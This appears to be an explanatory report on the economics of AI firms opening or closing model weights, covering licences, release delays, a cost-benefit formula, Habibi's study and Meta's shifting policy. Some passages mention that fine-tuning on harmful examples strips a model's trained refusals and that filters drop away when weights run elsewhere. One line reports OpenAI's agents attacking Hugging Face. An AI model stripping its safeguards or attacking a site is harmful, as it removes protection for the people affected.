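# What predicts whether AI firms open or close their model weights

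## What a firm decides when it releases a model

An AI model that powers a chatbot consists mainly of a program that lays out a long series of calculations and the numbers those calculations use, which are called weights. There are often hundreds of billions of them. The developer starts with random weights and adjusts them over weeks or months of training until the model gives useful answers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and most of what that money buys is a file of weights.

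Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and large enough computers can run the model without its developer, so a firm that trains a model has to decide who gets the weights. If anyone may download them, the model is open-weight, whatever conditions the licence attaches. If the firm keeps them, the model is closed, and customers use it through the firm's apps or its API, a paid connection that sends their requests to the firm's computers and returns the answers.

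"Open-source" is a stricter term, though news reports often use it for any model with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that they have access to the weights, the code that produced them and information about the training data. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open-source practice in organisations, list the research models OLMo and Pythia as meeting the definition, and Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as failing it.

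Developers once routinely published their models' weights, as with the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012 and OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and released it about nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. Meta moved from the open-weight Llama series to the closed Muse Spark in spring 2026, and in October it published the weights of a later version.

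### What a holder of the weights can do

When a customer uses a model through an API, the firm can log requests, refuse them, raise the price or withdraw the model. It can do none of this when someone runs the weights on their own machines. The requests also stay on those machines, which matters to a hospital or a law firm with confidential files.

Anyone who has the weights can also "fine-tune" the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Developers do this to adapt a model to a minority language, for example, or to legal drafting. Some closed firms sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but they see the training material and keep the altered model on their own computers.

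People who run a model's weights themselves can also remove its safeguards. The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests and filters its inputs and outputs. The filters run on the developer's computers, so anyone who runs the weights elsewhere can leave them out. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but Bengio and colleagues explain that further training on harmful examples can undo them. They report that removing dangerous material from the training data beforehand makes a model about ten times more resistant to such tampering than adding defences afterwards, though it may reduce useful abilities.

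Removing a model's restrictions, or starting from a model with few, also has defensive uses. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models, leading closed models refused Hugging Face's requests for help, so the company defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*.

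Finally, anyone who downloads an open model can keep it for good, so the developer cannot retire it. The developer also cannot fix a flaw for every user at once, as it could with a closed model, because each copy stays the same until its holder installs an update.

Size limits all of this in practice. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest generally available model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in working memory. Most people who use such a model rent access from a hosting company, so openness gives them a choice of hosts and some assurance that the model will stay available. By contrast, Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer runs on a PC with a single consumer graphics card, as Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model*.

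### From closed to fully open

A developer can deny outsiders all access to a model, publish everything about it, or choose one of several arrangements in between. The scale below adapts the one that Bengio and colleagues use, but splits their open-weight step in two because licences now differ so much.

| Step | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The general public has no access | Mythos, which Anthropic at first declined to release publicly |
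| App only | Use the model inside the firm's own product | Midjourney v7, an image generator |
| API | Build the model into their own software | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt it, on the firm's computers | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | Download, run and alter it, within limits | Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Do the same for almost any purpose | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
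| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study and repeat the training | BLOOM, from the BigScience research project |
| Weights, data and code, all published | Inspect and rebuild the whole model | Switzerland's national model |

The order is a little artificial because it combines two scales: how free the licence is and how much the developer publishes about what went into the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro has a freer licence than BLOOM, but DeepSeek published less of what went into it. Commercial firms seldom go as far as the last two steps, so their decision is nearly always about the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the open-source definition. The Swiss model came from a public consortium with public supercomputers.

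### Four parts of the decision

A firm's release decision has four parts, each of which an observer can measure, so "open or closed" is too coarse a description.

A firm first decides which model to release. Moonshot releases its flagship. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the November release of the same model that Moonshot was already selling through its apps and API. Meta announced a model with 816 billion weights on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), but it is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, as Kitson (2026) noted in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The gap between a firm's flagship and its best open model, in benchmark points or months, measures this part of the decision better than classifying the firm as open or closed.

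A firm also chooses the release delay, the time between a model's launch and the day its weights can be downloaded. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026). This ten-day delay is typical of Chinese firms and far shorter than the usual American one. Mozilla's September ranking of leading models had a separate category for weights that a firm had promised but not yet released.

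Firms also change a model between launching it and releasing its weights. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks before it published the weights, which raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Meta put Muse Spark Open through extra safety training and checked it against an internal risk framework (Chen 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). The downloadable model may therefore behave differently from the one the firm launched.

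Licences vary just as widely. DeepSeek V4-Pro uses the MIT licence, which permits almost anything, and Alibaba's mid-sized Qwen3.8-27B uses the similarly permissive Apache 2.0. The Chinese firm MiniMax released M2.7 in April under a licence that forbade all commercial use without written permission. Two months later it relaxed the rule for M3, whose licence requires only a credit and a one-off notice to the company from products that earn up to $20 million a year. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a comparison of recent licences by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, lists these terms and also covers the clauses that Moonshot and Alibaba aim at large hosting companies. Some licences also restrict use by location. The licence for MiniMax's video model H3 excludes users in the United States, where Hollywood studios are suing the company over copyright, and in the European Union, Britain and South Korea,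 where the company regards the rules as unsettled.

A licence protects weights less well than keeping them on a private server, because it restrains only people who choose to comply or whom the firm can sue. RedMonk points out that it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, a licence that relies on copyright loses its legal basis.

The last part is whether the firm can undo its choice. A firm can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot close a model once it has released the weights. Hosting sites can delete the model, which stops casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy can pass it on. In 2023, for example, Meta offered the weights of the first Llama only to approved researchers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, recounts that Meta announced the model on 24 February, that the weights leaked to the public on 3 March,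 and that Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. In July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

A firm can reverse its release policy for the next model, and Alibaba has done so more than once. In 2023 it required services with over 100 million monthly users to submit a special application. It later moved many models to Apache 2.0, and in 2026 it put new conditions on its flagship model. Such reversals can be counted for each firm.

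### How many models are open

In September 2026, the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk classed 51% of the 96 models it was tracking as open in some form. Björkegren's count of major releases from late 2022 to August 2025 shows almost the same split, with 23 open and 24 closed.

Both figures depend on which developers are counted, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Björkegren started with an earlier list of releases that was almost entirely closed and added developers that mostly publish their weights, but left out Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent. A broader count would include far more open models. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of only open models, lists 817 from 270 organisations, and Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). A figure near one half describes the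 well-known models of well-known firms, and is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that such a firm's next release will be open.

It doesn't show how models rank, though. On 1 September, according to Mozilla, the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of benchmarks, were closed and the next four were open. It also doesn't show how much people use each model. In August, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, had open weights. But OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate open models' share of use.

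Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most popular models on its site accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Models with under a billion weights account for 83% of historical downloads where the size is known, and those with over 100 billion account for about 1%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻.

The phrase "open in some form" also puts DeepSeek V4-Pro in the same class as a model that nobody may use commercially. And a count of models obscures what individual firms do. A company that publishes ten small models but keeps its flagship, its main source of income, closed would score 91% open. Forecasting a firm's behaviour requires knowing whether it releases its strongest model, how soon, and on what terms.

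### The decision as a sum

A firm gains and loses by publishing weights, and it should publish when the gains are larger. Written out, the comparison with keeping the model closed is

V = A + C + P − R − H − L

and the firm opens the model if V is greater than zero. The terms are:

- A, future adoption: the later value of the users and developers who take up the model because they can host it and build on it.
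- C, sales of complements: extra profit on products that sell better when the model is free, such as chips or cloud computing.
- P, political and recruiting gains: favour with governments, and easier hiring of researchers who want others to use their work.
- R, lost model revenue: income from customers who would have paid the firm for access and now run the model themselves or buy it from another host.
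- H, help given to rivals: what competitors gain by studying the weights, building on them or training their own models on the outputs.
- L, expected legal and safety costs: the chance of lawsuits, fines or a damaging misuse, multiplied by what each would cost the firm.

The cost of training does not enter the decision, because the firm has already spent it. Moonshot shows how large A can be. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights could spread the model well beyond Moonshot's own machines. As an example of H, most US open models with over 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to the same summer report from Hugging Face.

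Each of the four parts of the decision affects this sum. In an invented example, a flagship has A = 60, C = 30 and P = 10 against R = 90, H = 20 and L = 10, all in millions of dollars. V is −20, so the firm keeps the model closed. If it adds a licence that requires large hosts to pay, it recovers 40 of the lost revenue but loses adopters worth 10. V rises to +10, and the firm publishes. A smaller model may need no such licence, because it earns little through the API (a low R) and small models attract most of the downloads.

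Delaying the release of weights shrinks R and H, because as newer models appear, an old one brings in less money and rivals learn less from it. Delay also shrinks A. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a firm that waits half a year may attract few users. Because nobody can recall published weights, a cautious firm will also want V to be comfortably above zero before it releases them, in case its estimate of L is too low.

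The terms are hard to measure, and firms seldom publish figures for them. Even with better figures, the calculation would be incomplete, because L includes only costs to the firm. Policy analysts instead use marginal risk, the danger that a release adds for everyone beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Most of that danger may fall on people who have no claim against the developer. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions, each acceptable by itself, can build up over successive releases into a large increase in total risk, to which a firm can contribute even if its own calculation is correct.

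## Whether the firm is ahead of or behind its rivals

Three terms in that sum depend on how a model compares with the others on the market: future adoption (A), lost model revenue (R) and help given to rivals (H). A firm with a mediocre model has few paying customers to lose by publishing it, and rivals would learn little from it, whereas a firm with the best model has many customers to lose and every rival would like a copy. The simplest prediction is therefore that a trailing firm will open its model and a leading firm will close it.

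### Why a trailing firm gains

If a firm's model is slightly worse than the best closed one, selling it through an API brings in little, because customers who want the best will buy from the leader and the firm would have to cut its price to attract the rest. If the firm publishes the weights, it also reaches people who need to run or retrain a model themselves, whom the leader cannot serve. Some of them write software for the model or improve it, and the firm can use their work in its next model.

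Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, looked for this effect after Meta released the first Llama in February 2023. The study compared activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, between about 6,400 people who had contributed to the code of language-model papers and about 4,800 who worked on popular software unrelated to AI. Depending on the method and period, the first group's activity rose by 40 to 140% relative to the second group's. Llama may not explain all of that, because language-model research was booming anyway and OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks later. When Habibi ended the count the day before GPT-4 came out, the increase was smaller but still clear.

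The AI engineer James Betker argues in *Open Weight Durability* that this benefit has shrunk. Outside developers built much of the early software for running and adapting open models, but he writes that most models are now so alike that the same tools work with any of them, including closed ones.

Publishing a model also pushes prices down. Any hosting company can sell access to it, and competition among hosts brings the price close to the cost of computing. The leader then has to cut its price or lose customers who can make do with a slightly weaker model. In a July 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task and scored within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the company's Intelligence Index, while Fable 5 cost $2.75. Among cheaper models, closed ones from OpenAI, Meta and xAI cost between $0.21 and $0.31 per task, a week after Z.ai's open GLM-5.2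 appeared at $0.32. The timing fits price competition, although the three firms may have settled their prices before GLM-5.2 appeared.

The leading labs worry that open models will stay good enough at a fraction of the cost, which would make models a commodity. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call that outcome disastrous for the labs' profit margins.

A price war over models helps a trailing firm only if it earns its money elsewhere. Meta earns its money from advertising, so low model prices cost it little and reduce its rivals' revenue. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so a hosting company that undercuts Anthropic with Kimi K3 undercuts Moonshot too.

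### Why a leading firm loses

Customers pay the leader a high price because they cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. If the leader published its weights, hosting companies could sell the same model within days and charge less for it because they had not paid to train it.

Rivals would also benefit from published weights. One quick way to learn from a stronger model is distillation, which means training another model on its answers to millions of questions. Firms often do this with their own models, as Meta did when it distilled the small Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. A rival can also distil a closed model through its API, but the owner can detect and block this, and usually forbids it in the terms of service. A rival that holds the weights can generate as many answers as its computers allow, unobserved. It can also see the probability that the model gives to every possible next word,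 and these probabilities are more useful for training a new model than the finished answers are. Or it can skip distillation and continue training the published model.

RedMonk attributes part of American firms' growing reluctance to publish weights to fear of distillation. A firm's view of distillation seems to depend on whether it would be copying or being copied. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of the practice in 2026, and the Trump administration promised a crackdown on Chinese firms that use it, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended distillation in August, when Meta was trailing, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Two months later Meta published its strongest open model under a licence whose conditions also cover the model's outputs.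 Lambert (2026) points out in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that this leaves it legally unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs.

### Habibi's test of the rule

Habibi also tested whether firms behave this way. From a list of AI models that Stanford University maintains, he took the 86 for which he had a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects on which random guessing earns 25 out of 100. For each model he calculated its lead, meaning its score minus that of the best open model available on its release date. He then fitted the equation

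P(open) = α + β(Q − Q\*) + γX

where Q is the model's score, Q\* is the best open score at the time, and X stands for other characteristics, such as whether the developer is a business. His estimate of β lay between −0.010 and −0.011. In other words, a model with a ten-point lead was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open than a model with no lead. Once he had taken the lead into account, the score itself made no difference.

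Businesses were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than other developers to open a model of a given quality. But Google, Meta and Microsoft, the three large technology companies in the data, were 21 points more likely to do so than other businesses. These three were therefore about as likely to open a model as a university or non-profit with a similar one.

These are correlations in a small sample, and the equation accounts for only about a third of the variation. Habibi also treated each model as a separate case, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produced most of the strongest closed ones. If those three firms stayed closed for other reasons, such as worries about misuse, the data would show much the same pattern. Nobody could repeat the study with MMLU today, because the leading models, open and closed, now score too close to the maximum for a ten-point lead to be possible.

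To explain the pattern, Habibi built a mathematical model of a firm that uses its AI in its own products and can also sell access to others. If the firm opens the AI, outsiders help improve it and the firm's products earn more. If the firm keeps it closed, it collects fees, but only its own work improves the AI, while customers who refuse to pay go on improving the open alternative. The fees it can charge rise with its lead over that alternative, so the firm does better to open its AI when its lead is below a certain size and to keep it closed when the lead is larger. A firm whose AI is worse than the best open one gains no users by publishing it, because users already have something better.

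Habibi's theory also predicts that firms owning a moderate share of the products that could use the AI have the most reason to open their models. A firm with few products of its own needs the fees, while a firm that owns most of them already makes most of the improvements itself and gains little from outside help. Habibi finds that a firm with a large lead would profit if the open community became less productive, which gives it a motive to lobby for restrictions on open models. He warns that his numbers are only illustrative, so the theory does not show how large a lead must be before a firm closes its models.

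Both the data and the theory measure a firm's lead against the best open model. A firm can trail OpenAI and still be well ahead of any model customers can download. Habibi's results suggest such a firm will often stay closed, whereas the simple rule about leaders and followers suggests it will open.

### How far open models trail

How long a firm's lead over open models lasts depends on the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and slightly wider than in October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Mozilla put the gap at 5 points by 1 September.

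*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures. It uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time, whereas the better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version. Each open model's lag is the number of days between a closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights becoming public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, and by then was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

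Changing a benchmark's tests can move the measured gap between rivals as much as a new model does. In July, Kimi K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. In September, after Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests, the same two models were six points apart, at 44 and 50, according to a post that the newsletter The Code archived. The new leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53, three points above Claude Fable 5.

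Open models are also further behind on some kinds of test than on others. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, put them four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on tests of cyber capabilities. A firm that matches the leaders today can therefore expect to stay ahead of every open model for roughly three or four months, and perhaps longer in specialised fields. After that, customers can download an open model about as good, and keeping the weights private protects much less revenue.

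### Meta from Llama 2 to Muse Spark Open

Meta has changed its policy on releasing weights often enough that the rule can be tested on Meta alone. In the table, the April and September 2026 scores come from different versions of the Intelligence Index, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Date | Model | Where it stood | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | 68.9 on MMLU, against 86.4 for GPT-4 | Published the same day |
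| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days behind the closed frontier | Published after 96 days |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced while still in training | Never published |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 52, against 57, 57 and 53 for the three leaders | Kept closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Much smaller than the leading models | Published, permissive licence |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 48, against 53 for the leaders and 44 for the best open models | Kept closed |
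| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Behind only Anthropic, level with OpenAI and Google | Kept closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | Published, restrictive licence |

Meta was clearly behind OpenAI when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. GPT-4, then four months old, beat Llama 2 by wide margins on MMLU and in mathematics and programming. Meta published the model's weights under a licence that let most businesses use it, which the first Llama's licence had not allowed.

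A year later Meta had nearly caught up. On Raschka's measure, the largest version of Llama 3.1 was closer to the best closed models at its release than DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3 later were at theirs. Zuckerberg published an essay with it, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, arguing that Meta should not have to depend on a competitor's closed technology, as it had on Apple's phones. He wrote that publishing a model gave away little because the race was so close, and cost Meta no sales because it did not sell access to its models. He also expected Llama to be the industry's most advanced model from the following year, so he was promising to keep it open even when Meta was in the lead.

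Meta never got into a position to keep that promise. In April 2025 it published two smaller Llama 4 models and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, whose weights it never released. *Life After Llama* recounts critics' allegations that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer, and began to rebuild its own AI research. On 30 July 2025, when Meta had no leading model to protect, Zuckerberg wrote in another essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open.

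Wang's team at Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without releasing its weights. The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) reported that the model ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It led on some tests of health questions and chart reading but lagged in programming. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include open models in future, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

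Muse Spark is an exception to the simple rule that firms behind their rivals open their models, because Meta closed it while behind three rivals. Comparing it with the best open model gives a better prediction. On Epoch AI's index, Muse Spark scored 155.1, only 2.6 points below the strongest closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro. It was at least five points ahead of the best open models then available, Kimi K2.5 (148.2) and GLM-5.1 (149.9), though the margins of error on these scores overlap.

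By 30 April, Meta had less of an advantage over open models to protect than it did three weeks earlier. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), two Chinese open models had reached 54 on the Intelligence Index, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched Muse Spark's 52. On Epoch AI's index, Muse Spark was still ahead of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, but its lead had shrunk.

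Meta began to reopen on 10 August, when it announced Muse Glimmer and Zuckerberg published a manifesto warning against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or governments. He also said Meta would give developers access to the stronger Muse Spark 1.2. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) noted that Chinese firms were by then leading in open models, with performance that rivalled the top American systems. But three weeks later, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights.

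The autumn releases fall on either side of Habibi's cut-off. Muse Spark 1.3 was four points ahead of the best open models, and Muse Wonder, launched in October, was further ahead. Meta kept both closed. Muse Spark Open, published on 15 October, was weaker than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and Lambert judged that it was probably a safety-trained version of Muse Spark 1.2. In Meta's own results, as summarised in 凤凰网's *Meta发布"美国最强"开放权重模型* (2026), it beat the listed competitors on two tests of office work and tool use but trailed both Chinese models in long programming tasks. Wang said in an interview that Meta would not usually open its strongest models, for reasons of safety and capability, but meant to go on publishing good ones.

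The licences are also stricter for the stronger models. Muse Glimmer, the weakest of these models, has the permissive Apache licence. Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement. An acceptable-use policy also restricts how the model may be used. Lambert expects many developers to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

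Which open model is a firm's strongest rival depends on who its customers are. Better open models were already available when Muse Spark Open came out, so in theory it should have attracted few users. But Lambert reports that Western open models win far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, and Muse Spark Open was easily the strongest American one at its release. For buyers who avoid Chinese models, it was the best open model available.

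Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, when it was the strongest open model in the world and close to the closed leaders. Muse Spark was similarly close to the leaders in April 2026, but Meta did not publish its weights. Meta's business had changed in between. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta did not sell access to its models, but Muse Spark came with a preview of a paid API for selected partners. Meta had also told investors to expect capital spending of $115 to $135 billion in 2026, up from $72 billion in 2025. A firm that doesn't sell access loses almost nothing by publishing its model, however good the model is, so a lead seems to discourage openness mainly once the firm has started to charge for access.

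The Next Web offers another explanation: Meta wanted to hide its new technical ideas from rivals while it caught up. On this account, H in the sum had risen as well as R. Meta also initially described Muse Spark as unsuitable for open release. We cannot tell these motives apart from the public record, because each would have led Meta to close the model in April.

### Firms that publish their old models

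A leading firm can also get some of the goodwill of openness by publishing a model it no longer relies on. Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and those of Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024, in August 2025. Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. xAI's flagship by then, Grok 4, scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index and stayed closed. The licence for Grok 2.5 forbade using it to train other AI models, so xAI was guarding against distillation even of a model it had replaced.

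By the time a firm opens an old model, open rivals have often released better ones. A month before xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, Alibaba had released the weights of a Qwen3 model that scored 145.8, less than two points below Grok 4. Grok 2.5 was a year old and had little to offer by comparison. That August, OpenAI similarly opened a new but weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8, two days before it launched the closed GPT-5, which scored 150.0. Habibi found that Google also kept its flagships closed and opened smaller models.

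The Chinese search company Baidu has reversed its policy on open models twice. It was among the first Chinese firms to launch a chatbot, and in 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, argued that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek's open R1 model became a worldwide success. The next month Baidu said it would open its coming Ernie 4.5 models, and on 30 June it published them under the Apache licence. This is what one would expect from a firm that had thought it was ahead and discovered it was not. In November 2025 Baidu returned to a closed flagship with Ernie 5.0, which fits less well because it had no clear lead over the Chinese open models of the time.

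### How long firms wait

Release delays also differ between leaders and followers. RedMonk found that Chinese firms typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after a model's launch, while American firms often take a hundred days or more, if they publish them at all. RedMonk attributes early delays largely to safety reviews and recent ones more often to commercial reasons. Meta's delays grew from none for Llama 2 to 96 days for Llama 3.1. Meta never released Behemoth, and it later published Muse Spark Open 190 days after launching Muse Spark.

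For a firm near the front, delaying the release of weights protects revenue only until open rivals match the model. With open models three or four months behind closed ones, a delay of a hundred days covers most of that period. A firm that competes mainly with other open models risks more by waiting, because its model may be out of date within weeks. The three best open models at the end of April 2026 had all come out in the same week. In October the American start-up Reflection and France's Mistral both announced models and their scores, but Meta published the weights of a stronger model before either firm had released its weights.

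A firm's nationality is hard to separate from its position relative to rivals, since nearly all the leading closed firms are American and nearly all the strongest open models are Chinese. If the delay before releasing weights depends on position, an American firm that is far behind would release quickly, and a Chinese firm near the front would start to wait.

### What a Chinese lab would do in the lead

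If a Chinese lab began to produce models that beat Claude and GPT, Betker does not believe it would release the weights. He thinks no company now publishing large models earns back their cost. In his view, open models exist because investors are currently putting too much money into AI, regulation is loose, publishing weights brings prestige, and OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead of everyone else. He accepts that the leaders of open labs sincerely support openness, but suspects they would stop or reduce releases if closing became profitable.

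His evidence is Meta, which he says promoted open weights while it was behind and halted them when it seemed to be ahead. Meta never led on the broad indexes, so its history supports a weaker claim, that a firm may close its weights once it is near the frontier and has something to sell. That is still bad news for open models, because it would apply to a Chinese lab before it took the lead. Moonshot fits the description fairly well, since it sells access to its models and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days behind the closed frontier, but it still published the model's weights.

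No Chinese lab has yet led, so nobody has been able to test Betker's prediction directly. A clean test would require a firm that normally publishes its flagship's weights within two weeks to launch a model that beats every closed model on the market. Betker would be wrong about that firm if it released the weights on its usual schedule, and probably right if it kept them or published only a weaker version.

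Some outcomes would be weak evidence about whether taking the lead makes a firm close its weights. Another closed flagship from Alibaba would not show that the lead had changed its policy, because it already kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed in April 2026, when that model scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index, well behind the American leaders. The Chinese government might also decide for a firm whether to open or close its weights. Raschka cautions that labs may reach a given score earlier with private models, so a Chinese model could top the public rankings without its maker being ahead.

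Smaller signs so far are mixed. RedMonk notes that open models often come first on benchmarks of long tasks, and firms released those models despite the lead. But Moonshot put a stricter licence on Kimi K3 than on K2, just as its models were catching up with the leaders. If Betker is right, a firm like Moonshot will probably tighten its terms further and take longer to publish weights before it stops releasing them, so a delay longer than Kimi K3's ten days would suggest that it is moving that way.

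## What else the firm sells

Most large AI developers also sell other things, such as chips, cloud computing, software or consulting, and a free model can raise sales of some of these. While Meta earned its money from advertising alone, giving Llama away cost it almost nothing. It closed its strongest models at about the time it began to charge for them.

Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as cheap printers raise demand for ink. A company that wants to use an AI model usually pays for access to the model, for the computing that runs it, and for people to build it into its systems. If the model becomes free, the whole project gets cheaper, more companies go ahead with it, and the suppliers of computing and consulting earn more. This gain is the term C in the sum. For a single firm it is roughly

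C = D × s × m

where D is the extra spending on the complement, s is the firm's share of that market and m is its profit margin.

Publishing a model's weights can be profitable for one owner and not for another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model would earn its owner $100 million a year in profit through an API, and publishing the weights would lead companies to spend an extra $400 million a year on chips to run it. A chip maker with 80% of the market and a 60% margin would gain 400 × 0.8 × 0.6 = $192 million a year. If it owned the model, it would lose the $100 million in API profit and still come out $92 million ahead. A firm that sells only API access would gain nothing from the chip sales, and other hosts would undercut its price. If it kept $15 million of its profit from customers who prefer to buy from the original developer, publishing would cost it $85 million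 a year.

Market share matters as much as the type of business. A chip maker with 10% of the market would gain only $24 million from the extra chip sales and lose $76 million overall; it would need about 42% of the market to break even. Interconnects predicts that the firms around open models will earn far more in total than the leading closed labs, but that many companies will share the money, so a developer with a small share would benefit little.

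Publishing a model's weights adds to a firm's sales only if outsiders who run the model then buy something from the firm. They need chips and computing, and some need consultants, but they don't need to buy more advertising. Some large businesses, such as advertising, are therefore not complements in this sense. A firm can use a closed model in its own search engine or shopping site without releasing it.

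### What customers pay for closed models

The other side of the comparison is R, the model revenue that a firm loses by publishing its weights. To estimate how large R might be, Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) examined usage and prices on OpenRouter, which carries just under 1% of the market for running language models. From May to September 2025, closed models there handled about 80% of the text and took more than 95% of the revenue. Closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average.

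Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, MIT's summary of the research, gives average prices that are further apart. Closed models average $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, a ratio of eight. (A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word.) The two sets of averages probably weight the models differently, but in both the price gap is far wider than the quality gap. At release, open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones, and they usually caught up within 13 weeks.

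Nagle and Yue then calculated what would happen if customers switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. Customers would have saved $24.8 billion in a market they estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025. With other estimates of the market's size and the number of switchers, the savings ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

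Closed developers would have lost the money that customers saved, so the figure roughly estimates the revenue that closed weights protect across the industry. It overstates the profit at stake, because part of the price covers computing, and the closed models may cost more to run than open ones. It also leaves out subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Customers may have had good reasons not to switch. Nagle and Yue suggest the cost of rebuilding software around another model, trust in a familiar supplier, and reluctance to use foreign models, but their data cannot distinguish between these reasons. In any case, a closed model keeps earning money for some time after a better open one appears. The same reluctance to switch would reduce the loss for a firm that published its weights, since some customers would keep buying from it.

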